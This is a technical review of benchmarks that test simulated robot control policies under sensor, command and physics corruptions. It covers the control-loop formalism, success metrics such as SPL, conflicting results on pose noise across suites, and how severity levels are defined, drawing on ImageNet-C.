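# Measuring how robust simulated robots are to sensor and dynamics corruption, and the case for standard severity scales

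## Background: testing a simulated robot under corruption

A robustness benchmark for embodied AI measures how well a robot's control software works when its sensors, commands or physics degrade. Researchers run a policy, the trained system that turns observations (and often a written instruction) into robot actions, many times in a physics simulator. They leave the robot undisturbed in some runs, called clean runs, and in others they blur the camera image, add noise to the arm's reported position, delay the commands or disable a motor. A corruption is a deliberate degradation of this kind that leaves the task unchanged, though many papers call it a perturbation. The benchmark then compares the policy's performance in the clean and corrupted runs.

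Simulation makes the necessary number of runs practical. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six physical robots; a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 881,500 simulated attempts in *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark of hardware faults. However, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) concede in *ROBUSTNAV*, an early benchmark for robot navigation, that a simulated corruption will always differ somewhat from its real counterpart.

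### The control loop

An episode is one attempt at a task and proceeds in discrete steps. At step t, the simulator holds a state xₜ, which records where every joint and object is and how it is moving. The policy receives an observation oₜ from the sensors rather than xₜ itself. The observation includes camera images, sometimes depth, and often the arm's reported pose. The policy uses oₜ and a description of the goal, g, to pick an action aₜ, and the physics engine computes the next state.

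oₜ = O(xₜ)

aₜ = π(oₜ, g)

xₜ₊₁ = T(xₜ, aₜ)

Here O stands for the sensors, π for the policy and T for the physics. Many policies use several recent observations, but the structure is the same. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the step limit is reached. A separate success checker uses the state x, not the observation o, so blurring the camera cannot change what counts as success.

A corruption can enter at several points in these three lines. A sensor corruption replaces O with a degraded O′ without changing the physical state at that moment. A language corruption replaces g with a garbled or reworded g′. A dynamics corruption replaces T with T′, so that the same command has a different physical effect. Tampering with the command on its way to the motors also counts as a dynamics corruption, because the robot does something other than the aₜ the policy issued. *LIBERO-MOR*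 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 22 corruptions in a similar way, into those that act before the policy computes anything, those that act between its output and the motors, and those that act on the simulated scene.

### Why a robot differs from an image classifier

A robot's action changes the state, and the state determines the next observation, so a mistake at step 10 alters the input at step 11. In image classification, the label given to one picture has no influence on the next picture.

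Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this for policies that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, and an episode lasts H steps. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, with each step costing between 0 and 1, then

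J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + H²ε.

The bound contains H squared because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Hε, and after the first mistake the robot may face situations that no demonstration covered, where it may err at each of up to H remaining steps. With H = 220 and ε = 0.001, a classifier would make 0.22 errors on average over 220 pictures, while the bound for the robot is 48.4. Some problems do reach quadratic growth. Where recovery is possible, the extra cost is at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining episode if the expert takes over afterwards. Here ε counts errors in the situations the policy itself reaches. With u = 3 and the same H and ε, this much lower bound is 0.66.

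A sensor corruption tends to raise ε because the policy chooses its actions using bad information. A dynamics corruption can carry the robot into unfamiliar states even when the policy gives every command the expert would have given.

Robot commands are usually continuous quantities, for which the theoretical results are worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator can have an execution error exponentially larger in H than its error on the expert's data, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. They also show that demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states limit this growth. Their experiments suggest that action chunking helps too, where the policy issues a short sequence of actions for the robot to execute before the next query. *Revisiting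 Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual reason for chunking, which is that fewer queries mean fewer occasions for errors to compound. Chen and colleagues use chunks of 10 steps in episodes of at most 220 steps, so the policy makes at most 22 decisions if the robot executes each chunk in full. However, the policy cannot correct for a disturbance in the middle of a chunk until the next query.

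Whether errors grow or shrink can also depend on the form of the command. Cui and colleagues rotated the frame in which the arm executes its commands, as a badly calibrated camera would. The policy X-VLA, which outputs absolute target poses, succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with the rotation and 97.6% without it. The success rates of the other seven policies tested on all four task suites fell to between 46.0% and 78.1%. They hypothesize that an absolute target allows repeated correction of the remaining gap, whereas errors in a series of small increments can add up.

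For these reasons, a corruption's effect on a classifier is a poor predictor of its effect on a robot. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared a standard image classifier with a camera-equipped robot that had to reach a given coordinate. Speckle noise cut the classifier's accuracy from 69.76% to 7.79%, while spatter (simulated dirt and droplets on the lens) cut it to 19.73%. Spatter hurt the robot more, cutting its success rate from 98.82% to 33.58%, compared with 67.42% under speckle. The loop may not fully explain this difference, since the robot also had a position sensor and compass that neither corruption affected.

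### The navigation and manipulation tasks

Two navigation tasks are common in this literature. Both took their usual form from a working group's recommendations, published in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). In point-goal navigation, the robot must reach specified coordinates. In object-goal navigation, it receives only an object category, such as "television", and must find an instance.

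In the version that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use, the robot starts at a random spot in an apartment it has never visited. Each forward action moves it 0.25 m, each turn rotates it by 30°, and an episode lasts at most 300 steps. To succeed, the robot must issue an explicit "end" action within 0.2 m of the target in point-goal navigation, or within 1.0 m of the object and with the object in view in object-goal navigation. Anderson and colleagues had insisted on the stop action so that merely passing the goal would not count as success. Object-goal navigation is much harder because the robot has no position sensor and has to recognise the object. The camera-only policies succeed in 31.05% of clean object-goal episodes, against 98.82% for point-goal navigation.

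The manipulation tasks come from LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed for a different purpose, the study of robots that learn one task after another. It contains 130 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. The robustness benchmarks use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

- LIBERO-Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and has to tell the right bowl from an identical one by its location.
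- LIBERO-Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different object.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay fixed, and only the thing to be done with them varies.
- LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10: the tasks take longer to complete.

LIBERO's success checker tests a list of logical conditions on the state, such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer), and the simulation stops once all of them hold. Unlike a navigating robot, the arm does not have to signal that it has finished.

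### Success rate and SPL

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. It depends on the rule for completion, which varies. For robots that follow verbal directions, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives the typical rule as stopping within 3 m of the goal, fifteen times the point-goal threshold above.

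Navigation papers usually add success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson and colleagues proposed as the primary measure. For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and pᵢ the length of the path the robot took. Take four episodes with a shortest path of 5 m each, in which the robot succeeds twice over 5 m, succeeds once over 10 m and fails once:

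Success rate = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 75%

SPL = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625

SPL can show damage that success rate misses. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied a model of a real wheeled robot's motion errors, point-goal success fell only from 98.82% to 96.00%, but SPL (which they report as a percentage) fell from 83.13 to 67.79, largely because the robot took longer routes.

SPL counts only distance, which is a problem for dynamics corruption in particular. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower the score. A robot that can no longer turn left can still face 30° to the left by making eleven turns to the right, with no effect on its SPL. In the Chattopadhyay experiment with one dead turning motor, success fell to 20.56%, yet dividing SPL by success rate gives an average path efficiency of 0.86 in the successful episodes,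 against 0.84 in the successful clean ones. Part of this will be selection, since the episodes that still succeed with such a fault are probably the easy ones. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL values from datasets with very different path lengths are not comparable. The LIBERO benchmarks avoid these problems by reporting only success rate, but this leaves no record of whether a success was slower or clumsier.

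### Attacks, task changes and training randomisation

Corruption differs from an adversarial attack in how the disturbance is chosen. An attacker searches for an input, often a tiny change to the image, that makes a particular policy fail. Benchmark designers fix the blur or the delay beforehand and apply the same one to every policy. Chen and colleagues, for instance, ran seven policies through a single fixed list of tasks, corruptions and random seeds. A successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, while a score under corruption measures how often a policy fails under one stated degradation. A deliberate search might still find something worse.

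Corruption is different from a change of task. Liu and colleagues define a task as a distribution of starting states and a goal condition, and corruption leaves the goal condition unchanged. If the goal condition changes, the policy may fail simply because it never learned the new task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes tests of this kind in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, including an unseen task in a familiar scene.

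The line between corruptions and scene changes is less clear. Chen and colleagues treat an irrelevant extra object on the table as a corruption, and Cui and colleagues raise and lower the table itself, although both changes alter the starting state. Whether the task remains possible matters more for interpreting the scores. Cui and colleagues checked that either a tested policy or a controller with access to the details of the fault had solved each condition. Without such a check, a score of zero may mean only that no policy could have completed the task.

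Training randomisation can use the same blur filters and friction settings as a benchmark, but developers apply them during training to make the policy robust, while a benchmark applies them afterwards to test whether it is. This distinction disappears if developers train on the benchmark's own corruptions, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask researchers not to do. Such training can raise success rates substantially under one kind of corruption and barely change them under others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, which has the same architecture but was also trained on the corruptions of another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. With the scene camera in a new position, OFT-Plus succeeded in 78.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.0%. On the eight kinds of fault that did not involve the scene camera, the two scored within two percentage points of each other.

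### The policies of 2026 and their clean scores

Most of the policies in the 2026 manipulation benchmarks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output robot actions and are built on a model trained on images and text. A smaller number are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. Nearly all have openly released weights, because outsiders can test few others. Understanding Robots finds almost no independent evaluation of the leading American companies' models, with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 the most prominent exception.

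The best of these policies score close to the maximum on clean LIBERO tasks. In the comparison table of *PLaW-VLA* (2026), the older OpenVLA averages 76.5% and the paper's own model 97.4%, and *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 episodes, or 98.35%. Some policies still score much lower. A reasoning model trained only on LIBERO averages 74.4% in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, and two of the nine policies that Cui and colleagues tested stay below 85%. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) argues that the remaining differences among the top policies are hard to interpret as better generalisation. These differences are also small compared with sampling error. Chen and colleagues ran 200 clean episodes per policy, which gives a score near 95% a standard error of about 1.5 points.

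Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released policies for 6,000 clean episodes each and found averages between 96.52% and 98.10%, a spread of 1.58 points. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as cameras, lighting and layout, the spread across the same six was 14.62 points. Only three of the six runs met the team's standard for strict comparison, but those three still had a spread of 1.36 points on the clean tasks and 14.62 on LIBERO-Plus. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 led π0.5 by 1.36 points on the clean tasks but trailed it by about 10 on LIBERO-Plus.

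## Corruption types and where they enter the control loop

Some robustness suites classify corruptions by the part of the control loop they affect, others by whether they are visible in a camera image, and others by whether they are present from the start of an episode or appear partway through. The loop's three equations provide a common test. With the state xₜ held fixed, a sensor corruption changes the observation, and a dynamics corruption changes the next state that a given command produces.

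### Navigation suites

In 2021, Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied seven visual and four dynamics corruptions. The visual ones affect only the colour image. Motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise and spatter come from ImageNet-C, a robustness benchmark for image classifiers. The team added low light, a cracked lens and a camera with half the usual field of view. The dynamics corruptions are:

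- Constant motion bias: the simulator draws an error at the start of the episode, of up to 0.15 m per forward move or 15° per turn, and applies it throughout.
- Stochastic motion bias: the simulator draws a new length for every forward move (mean 0.25 m, standard deviation 0.1 m) and a new angle for every turn (mean 30°, standard deviation 10°).
- Motion drift: each forward move veers 10° to one side, which shifts the robot sideways by up to 0.25 × sin 10° ≈ 0.043 m.
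- Motor failure: either the left-turn or the right-turn command fails for the whole episode.

Constant errors accumulate faster than random errors of similar size. Over 20 forward moves, a constant error of 0.1 m per move adds up to 2 m. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 m. Point-goal navigation is the only task in which the robot has a position sensor to reveal either kind of error.

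Both kinds of motion bias stand in for friction, because the simulator could not yet vary friction across the floor. Constant bias imitates an unfamiliar floor material, and stochastic bias imitates a floor with slippery and rough patches. The benchmark also lets a robot practise in the corrupted surroundings for about 166,000 steps before the test, as long as it receives no feedback on whether it is succeeding at the task.

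*NavTrust* (2026), a later navigation suite, corrupts depth readings and instructions as well as colour images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a clean depth sensor reduced the damage from corruption, so a suite that leaves depth uncorrupted may overrate robots that rely on it.

### Manipulation suites

Chen and colleagues divide the 22 corruptions of LIBERO-MOR among five entry points:

- Vision (ten): Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, JPEG compression, brightness, shadow, splashes, occlusion, camera shake and a shifted camera.
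- Language (four): paraphrases, vague instructions, irrelevant extra clauses and typing errors.
- Proprioception, the arm's report of its own position (three): noise on the joint angles, noise on the hand pose, and a missing report.
- Action (three): noisy, delayed and dropped commands.
- Environment (two): altered mass and friction of objects, and extra objects on the table.

Each corrupted episode contains exactly one of the 22 corruption types at one of three severity levels. With 40 tasks and five random seeds, each policy is tested on 13,200 corrupted episodes (40 × 22 × 3 × 5) and 200 clean ones.

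Cui and colleagues restrict LIBERO-RIG to eleven faults in the robot's hardware and setup, and sort them by visibility. A fault is observable if it changes at least one camera image while the arm and objects stay where they are. A latent fault leaves every image unchanged and reaches the policy only through the arm's motion or its reported position. If commands execute in a rotated frame, for example, the first image of the episode is identical to the clean one, and the policy has no evidence of the fault until the arm moves in the wrong direction. The team calls worn or oversized gripper pads weakly observable because they appear only in close-range views from the wrist camera.

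This division cuts across the one between sensors and dynamics:

| | Visible in a camera image | Not visible in any camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what the policy receives | Scene camera's orientation, position or field of view; wrist camera's mounting | Noise on the reported hand pose |
| Changes what a command does | Gripper pads (close-range views only) | Rotated command frame; commands too strong or too weak; different control rate |
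| Changes the starting arrangement | Robot base moved; table raised or lowered | None in the suite |

This distinction affects how to make a policy more robust, because training on varied images gives it no examples of faults that leave the images unchanged. The policy has to infer such a fault by comparing what it commanded with what happened, and many policies don't use the history they would need to do this.

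*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) concentrates on the camera stream during an episode. Some of its tests hide the target object, the gripper or a whole camera view. Others delay, freeze or replay images from one camera while the other stays current. Another group makes the two views inconsistent in the number of objects or in an object's presence, position or state. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.0% of clean episodes, 76.7% of those with inconsistent object counts and 46.5% of those with inconsistent target positions.

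One test applies only to world-action models that generate images of the future. The policy receives one real image at the start, and the simulator then replaces each new image with the policy's own prediction. From that point, the visual part of the observation no longer depends on the state. LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and on the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long it fell from 98.0% to 22.0%.

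A policy that scores high on a masking test may not be robust. The six policies tested on *LIBERO-VPro* still succeeded in 81.0% to 93.4% of episodes with the target object masked. They may have been reaching for the object's usual location. When the experimenters moved the target and put another object in its usual place, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 4.25% of episodes and π0.5 in 22.25%. The paper therefore treats masking and contradiction as diagnostic tests, in which a higher score is not always better.

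*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also distinguishes disturbances by when they begin. Its 22 static shifts take effect before the policy starts and keep the same parameters for the whole episode. Each of its 20 runtime shifts has a trigger that depends on what has happened so far in the episode. These shifts include a target that moves during the task, a new obstacle, a camera failure and a temporary delay. The suite groups both kinds under six headings: condition, environment, observation, execution, robot and language.

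A change made during the task can lower success more or less than one present from the start. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the receptacle had a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when the receptacle moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the change was present from the start and in 60.8% when it came during the task. A late camera change leaves the first part of the episode clean, which may account for some of that difference. The paired changes are also of the same kind but not matched in measured size, so they do not isolate the effect of timing.

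The amount of testing varies as much as the design:

| Suite | Corruptions | Scale of testing |
|---|---|---|
| RobustNav, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 7 visual, 4 dynamics | 1,100 point-goal and 1,095 object-goal test episodes in 15 apartment scenes |
| LIBERO-MOR, by Chen and colleagues | 22 at five entry points | 7 policies, 93,800 episodes |
| LIBERO-RIG, by Cui and colleagues | 11 hardware faults | 9 policies, 881,500 episodes |
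| *LIBERO-VPro* | 12 categories, 96 settings | 6 policies, about 196,000 simulated episodes and 200 on a physical arm |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | 22 static, 20 runtime | 17 policies, 335 altered versions of 8 test tasks |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* contains another 1,313 altered tasks, but these are for training. In each of six rounds, its reviewers watched two recorded attempts at every altered task and corrected or removed the tasks that had become impossible or ambiguous.

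### Camera shake

Some sensor corruptions are harder to distinguish from dynamics corruptions because they change the simulated scene. Chen and colleagues list camera shake under vision, but the parameter table in their appendix gives its injection point as "Scene", as it does for brightness, shadow and the shifted camera. For these four, the software moves a simulated camera or changes a simulated light, whereas for motion blur it edits the finished picture. All five are sensor corruptions under the test given above, because only the image changes when the arm and objects are held fixed.

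*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is less consistent. It puts a static camera change under observation but the matching runtime change under environment, and it puts static occlusion under environment but runtime occlusion under condition. An average for "environment" in one suite can therefore include faults that another suite would count as vision, and even within *LIBERO-Pro2.0* the static and runtime averages for the same heading cover different faults.

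The motion blur that Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply is meant to imitate a jittery robot, but the simulated robot moves as smoothly as before. On a real robot, whatever shakes the camera may also shake the arm. The experiment isolates the fault's effect on the image, so it may understate the fault's full effect.

### Stale images and delayed commands

A stale image is a sensor corruption and a delayed command is a dynamics corruption. Yet the two can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose that the policy uses only the latest observation and chooses one command at every step. If all its observations are d steps old, the command executed at step t is

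π(oₜ₋d, g).

If the observations are current but commands take d steps to arrive, the command executed at step t is the one that the policy chose at step t − d. That command is also π(oₜ₋d, g). After the first d steps, the robot obeys the same equation in both cases:

xₜ₊₁ = T(xₜ, π(O(xₜ₋d), g)).

An observer could not tell from the robot's motion alone which fault was present. The faults are no longer equivalent when only some inputs are delayed, because the policy then receives a mix of old and new information. *LIBERO-VPro* delays one camera at a time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.15% of episodes with the scene camera delayed and in 10.90% with the wrist camera delayed. Five of the six policies did worse with the wrist camera delayed, while LaWAM did worse with the scene camera delayed.

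The effect of a delay also depends on the task. On a physical arm, the experimenters delayed the scene camera by one replanning cycle, the time between two queries to the policy. When π0.5 had to pick up and place an object, the delay reduced its successes from ten in ten attempts to two. When it only had to move an object across the table, it still succeeded in all ten. Ten attempts per condition give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

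Researchers disagree about whether a test of policies should include delay. Chen and colleagues include delayed commands, under which the seven policies keep between 42.34% and 58.76% of their clean success rate. Cui and colleagues measured delay in a pilot study but left it out of the score, although it was the most destructive fault they had found. A delay of 400 ms cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They argue that an engineer can remove the problem without changing the policy, by making the robot wait for the arm to settle before requesting new commands. Waiting does no harm in LIBERO because nothing else in the scene moves by itself.

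The same remedy would work for a camera with a constant delay. Once the arm has been still for d steps, an image that is d steps old shows the present scene. If tests with delayed commands measure the surrounding software rather than the policy, tests with delayed images do too, at least in scenes where objects stay still. This argument would not apply to objects on a moving conveyor belt or to a camera that has frozen permanently.

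### A changed control rate

The control rate is the number of commands the robot executes per second. The LIBERO policies learned from demonstrations at 20 Hz, and Cui and colleagues test them at rates from 5 to 100 Hz. They class the change as latent because it does not alter an image of a stationary arm, but it affects both the sensing and acting halves of the loop.

Changing the control rate changes the dynamics because each command has more or less time to take effect. At 20 Hz the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command large movements. At 5 Hz it completes about 64%. Replaying the same sequence of eight commands moved the hand 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

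The observations change because the policy sees the scene less often. OpenVLA-OFT issues eight commands per query, which last 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. To find out which effect did the damage, the team varied the execution rule at 5 Hz. The figures below are success rates as a percentage of the policy's own clean rate:

| Rule at 5 Hz | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9% | 50.0% |
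| Four times as much simulated time | 20.6% | 80.4% |
| Original time between queries restored | 80.3% | 89.0% |

Restoring the query interval recovered most of OpenVLA-OFT's performance, even though the arm still moved too far on each command. The policy's main difficulty was acting for too long on an old image, although a comparison of single steps would classify the fault as purely dynamic. Extra time helped π0.5 much more. That policy normally issues five commands per query, so it had never gone as long without a new image. Cui and colleagues point out that the two remedies interact, so their effects cannot simply be added.

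### A narrower field of view

A narrower lens changes only the image, so it is a sensor corruption, but it may still change what counts as success. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cut the field of view from 79° to 39.5°, which reduces the width the camera covers at a distance of 1 m from 1.65 m to 0.72 m. Object-goal navigation requires the object to be in view at the end. If the checker uses the narrowed view, the robot has to face the object more accurately, and some stops that would have counted in a clean run become failures.

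LIBERO's success checker ignores the cameras, so a camera fault cannot affect the check itself. A changed lens or a moved camera can still push an object out of the picture. Cui and colleagues replayed demonstrations under every altered camera and found that at least one object needed for the task was practically invisible to the altered camera in 5.0% of the camera-fault episodes. The wrist camera may still show the object, so those episodes are not necessarily impossible. The losses under camera faults are also too large for missing objects to explain. In one condition of the LIBERO-Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of episodes even though every necessary object was visible.

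### Conflicting results on pose noise

Accounts from two suites conflict on noise in the reported hand pose, which seems a straightforward sensor corruption. Cui and colleagues add random errors to the hand position and orientation that the policy receives. The controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor forces, still reads the true values. With errors of 10 mm and 2° (all noise figures here are standard deviations), the eight policies tested on all four task suites succeeded in 93.1% of episodes, compared with 93.2% without noise.

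Part of this result is trivial, because the noise cannot affect NORA and MolmoAct, which never receive the reported pose. The other six policies average 96.2% in clean episodes and 91.5% under the strongest noise, 50 mm and 8°. X-VLA, which has to work out its absolute targets from the reported pose, accounts for most of the loss, falling from 97.6% to 77.7%. The remaining five lose at most four points each, apparently because they locate the arm in the camera images.

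Two further experiments on OpenVLA-OFT, both in LIBERO-Spatial, support this explanation. Replacing the report with random or frozen values left the success rate at 97.0%, the same as in clean episodes. The team then added the noise to the controller's own estimate of the hand pose. Errors of 2 mm and 5 mm did not lower the success rate, but it fell to 89.0% at 10 mm and 47.0% at 20 mm. With 20 mm of noise in the report alone, it was 96.0%. A controller with a false estimate corrects for displacements that never happened and moves the arm to the wrong place. The controller test used only 100 episodes per noise level, but the 49-point difference is far larger than chance would produce.

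In a real arm, a faulty joint sensor would probably mislead both the policy and the controller. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their scored test understates such a fault. The test represents an error in the data sent to the policy, not a failure inside the control system.

Chen and colleagues find pose noise far more harmful. They apply position errors of 10 to 50 mm and rotation errors of 5 to 15°, and their seven policies retain on average 39.1% of their clean success rate. Only occlusion does more damage, with 32.7%. The choice of policies cannot explain the disagreement, since both teams tested π0.5 and the same released version of OpenVLA-OFT:

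| Test | Noise | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, clean | None | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, strongest | 50 mm, 8° | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, clean | None | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, mildest | 10 mm, 5° | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, strongest | 50 mm, 15° | 11.5% | 31.0% |

The larger rotation errors in LIBERO-MOR cannot explain why its mildest setting (10 mm and 5°) does more damage to OpenVLA-OFT than the other suite's strongest setting (50 mm and 8°). Rotation might still contribute to the losses at 15°.

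The test harness, the software that connects each policy to the simulator, probably explains part of the gap. In LIBERO-MOR, JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see and should be almost harmless, yet OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 92.5% to 70.0% under it, and π0.5's falls from 97.0% to 74.5%. π0.5 never exceeds 76.0% on any of the 22 corruptions at their mildest level. This suggests that something other than the named corruption differs between the clean and corrupted runs. However, π0.5 reaches 93.0% with five extra objects on the table, so the deficit is not universal.

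Measured against its score under light compression, π0.5 loses only 6 more points under the mildest pose noise. Under the strongest, it still loses 43.5 points, and OpenVLA-OFT loses 58.5. A fault in the harness could therefore explain most of π0.5's loss at the mildest setting, but not the steep decline at stronger settings. Chen and colleagues also disclose that some of these two policies' runs under corruption carry the identifier of an older test list. They kept those runs after matching them to the current list.

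A difference in entry point would explain the decline better. In their main text, Chen and colleagues list pose noise among the corruptions that modify the policy's inputs, which is where noise enters in the harmless version of the test. But their parameter table lists the injection point as "State" for pose noise and "Sensor" for the missing position report. If "State" means an estimate that the controller also uses, large losses are to be expected.

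Some of the policies' results also suggest that the pose noise reaches the controller. When LIBERO-MOR replaces every position report with zeros, π0.5 succeeds in 70.5% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 64.5%, no worse than when only a tenth of the reports are missing. Under the strongest pose noise, they fall to 31.0% and 16.5%. A policy that succeeds without the reports should be little affected by errors in them, unless plausible false values disrupt it more than zeros do. However, noise on the joint angles also carries the "State" label and does much less harm, with π0.5 at 72.5% under the strongest setting, so the label alone does not establish that the noise reaches the controller.

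With every report set to zero, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 6.5% of episodes in LIBERO-MOR, yet random and frozen reports did not affect it in the experiment by Cui and colleagues. Zeros may lie far outside the range of its training data, or the two harnesses may prepare the report differently before the policy receives it. The task suites may also matter, since the LIBERO-RIG experiment covered only LIBERO-Spatial. Running OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-MOR software with noise first in the report alone and then in the controller alone would show whether the entry point is responsible.

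## How severity levels are set

For each corruption, the designers of a benchmark list several settings in order, usually starting with the mildest. This list is the corruption's severity ladder, and a severity level is a position on it, so "level 3" is the third setting. The level number alone does not measure how strong the corruption is, because that depends on the settings the designers chose.

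### ImageNet-C and the five-level convention

Five-level severity scales come from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the test images of a standard object-recognition dataset. Each type has five levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, which gives 75 versions of every image. Some types also vary at random within a level, so that no two images get the same fog.

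Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing" and argue that this range makes the test of each corruption type comprehensive. Their error score adjusts for differences in difficulty between types. Fog, they point out, often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but the benchmark gives all five levels equal weight, so it does not reflect how often each intensity occurs.

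The parameter values are in the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. YAMLE, a machine-learning library that adapts this code, has the following ladders for pictures of normal ImageNet size:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation, as a fraction of the pixel range) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise (share of pixels replaced) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
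| Brightness (amount added) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast (share kept) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Defocus blur (radius in pixels) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| JPEG quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

No common rule generates these lists. Gaussian noise grows by about half at each level, for instance, while brightness rises by a fixed amount.

In a few cases, even the order of the levels is a matter of judgement. Between levels 1 and 2 of glass blur, two of the three parameters rise, but the number of passes over the image falls from two to one. Spatter is water at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5. The saturation corruption makes colours paler at levels 1 and 2 and more vivid from level 3 upwards, so level 3 is not a stronger version of level 2.

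Two disturbances of the same size may not have the same effect. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles. For a pixel of brightness x (from 0 to 1), the code produces noise with a standard deviation of √(x/c), where c falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. A mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) therefore gets a standard deviation of 0.20 at level 3, slightly more than the 0.18 of Gaussian noise. Yet in *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods of steering image models, Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of the image model CLIP from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4. This may be because shot noise is weaker in the dark parts of a picture. *SwordBench* omits level 5 because corruption at that level often hides the target object.

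### What RobustNav took over

Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew partly on ImageNet-C for RobustNav's seven visual corruptions. Motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise, spatter and low light have numbered severity levels; the other two do not. The main results use level 5, labelled "worst", and the supplement adds level 3. Speckle noise and spatter belong to a set of four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied, separately from ImageNet-C's 15 main types, for checking models during development.

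Corruptions with the same name in ImageNet-C and RobustNav do not always use the same operation. For defocus blur, the ImageNet-C code spreads each point of light evenly over a disc, while the RobustNav supplement describes a Gaussian filter, which concentrates the light near the centre. The same severity level could therefore produce different amounts of blur even if both scales had the same parameter values.

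The cracked lens, the narrow field of view and all the dynamics corruptions have a single setting each. A drift of 10° per forward move has no level number, so readers can't tell whether it is as severe as level 2 or level 5 blur. Some of these corruptions could easily have had several levels. For example, the results table lists the model of a real robot's motion errors with a noise multiplier of 1.0, and other multipliers could have defined other levels. Motor failure is harder to grade because the turn command either works or does not, although a designer could make it fail in a chosen share of attempts.

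One dynamics corruption, stochastic motion bias, does have a physical reference point. Even in clean runs, the simulated robot's movements vary slightly, with standard deviations of 0.005 m per forward move and 0.5° per turn, calibrated on a real wheeled robot called LoCoBot. Stochastic motion bias raises both figures 20-fold, to 0.1 m and 10°. That multiple is more informative than a level number would be.

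### Hand-picked settings

In the manipulation suites, a "level" can mean a hand-picked setting, a physical magnitude or a class based on test results. LIBERO-MOR is the clearest example of hand-picked settings. Chen and colleagues give every corruption three levels, which they also call easy, medium and hard:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian image noise (standard deviation, as a fraction of the pixel range) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
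| Motion blur (filter size) | 5 px | 9 px | 15 px |
| Defocus blur (standard deviation) | 0.5 px | 1.7 px | 4.0 px |
| JPEG quality | 90 | 50 | 20 |
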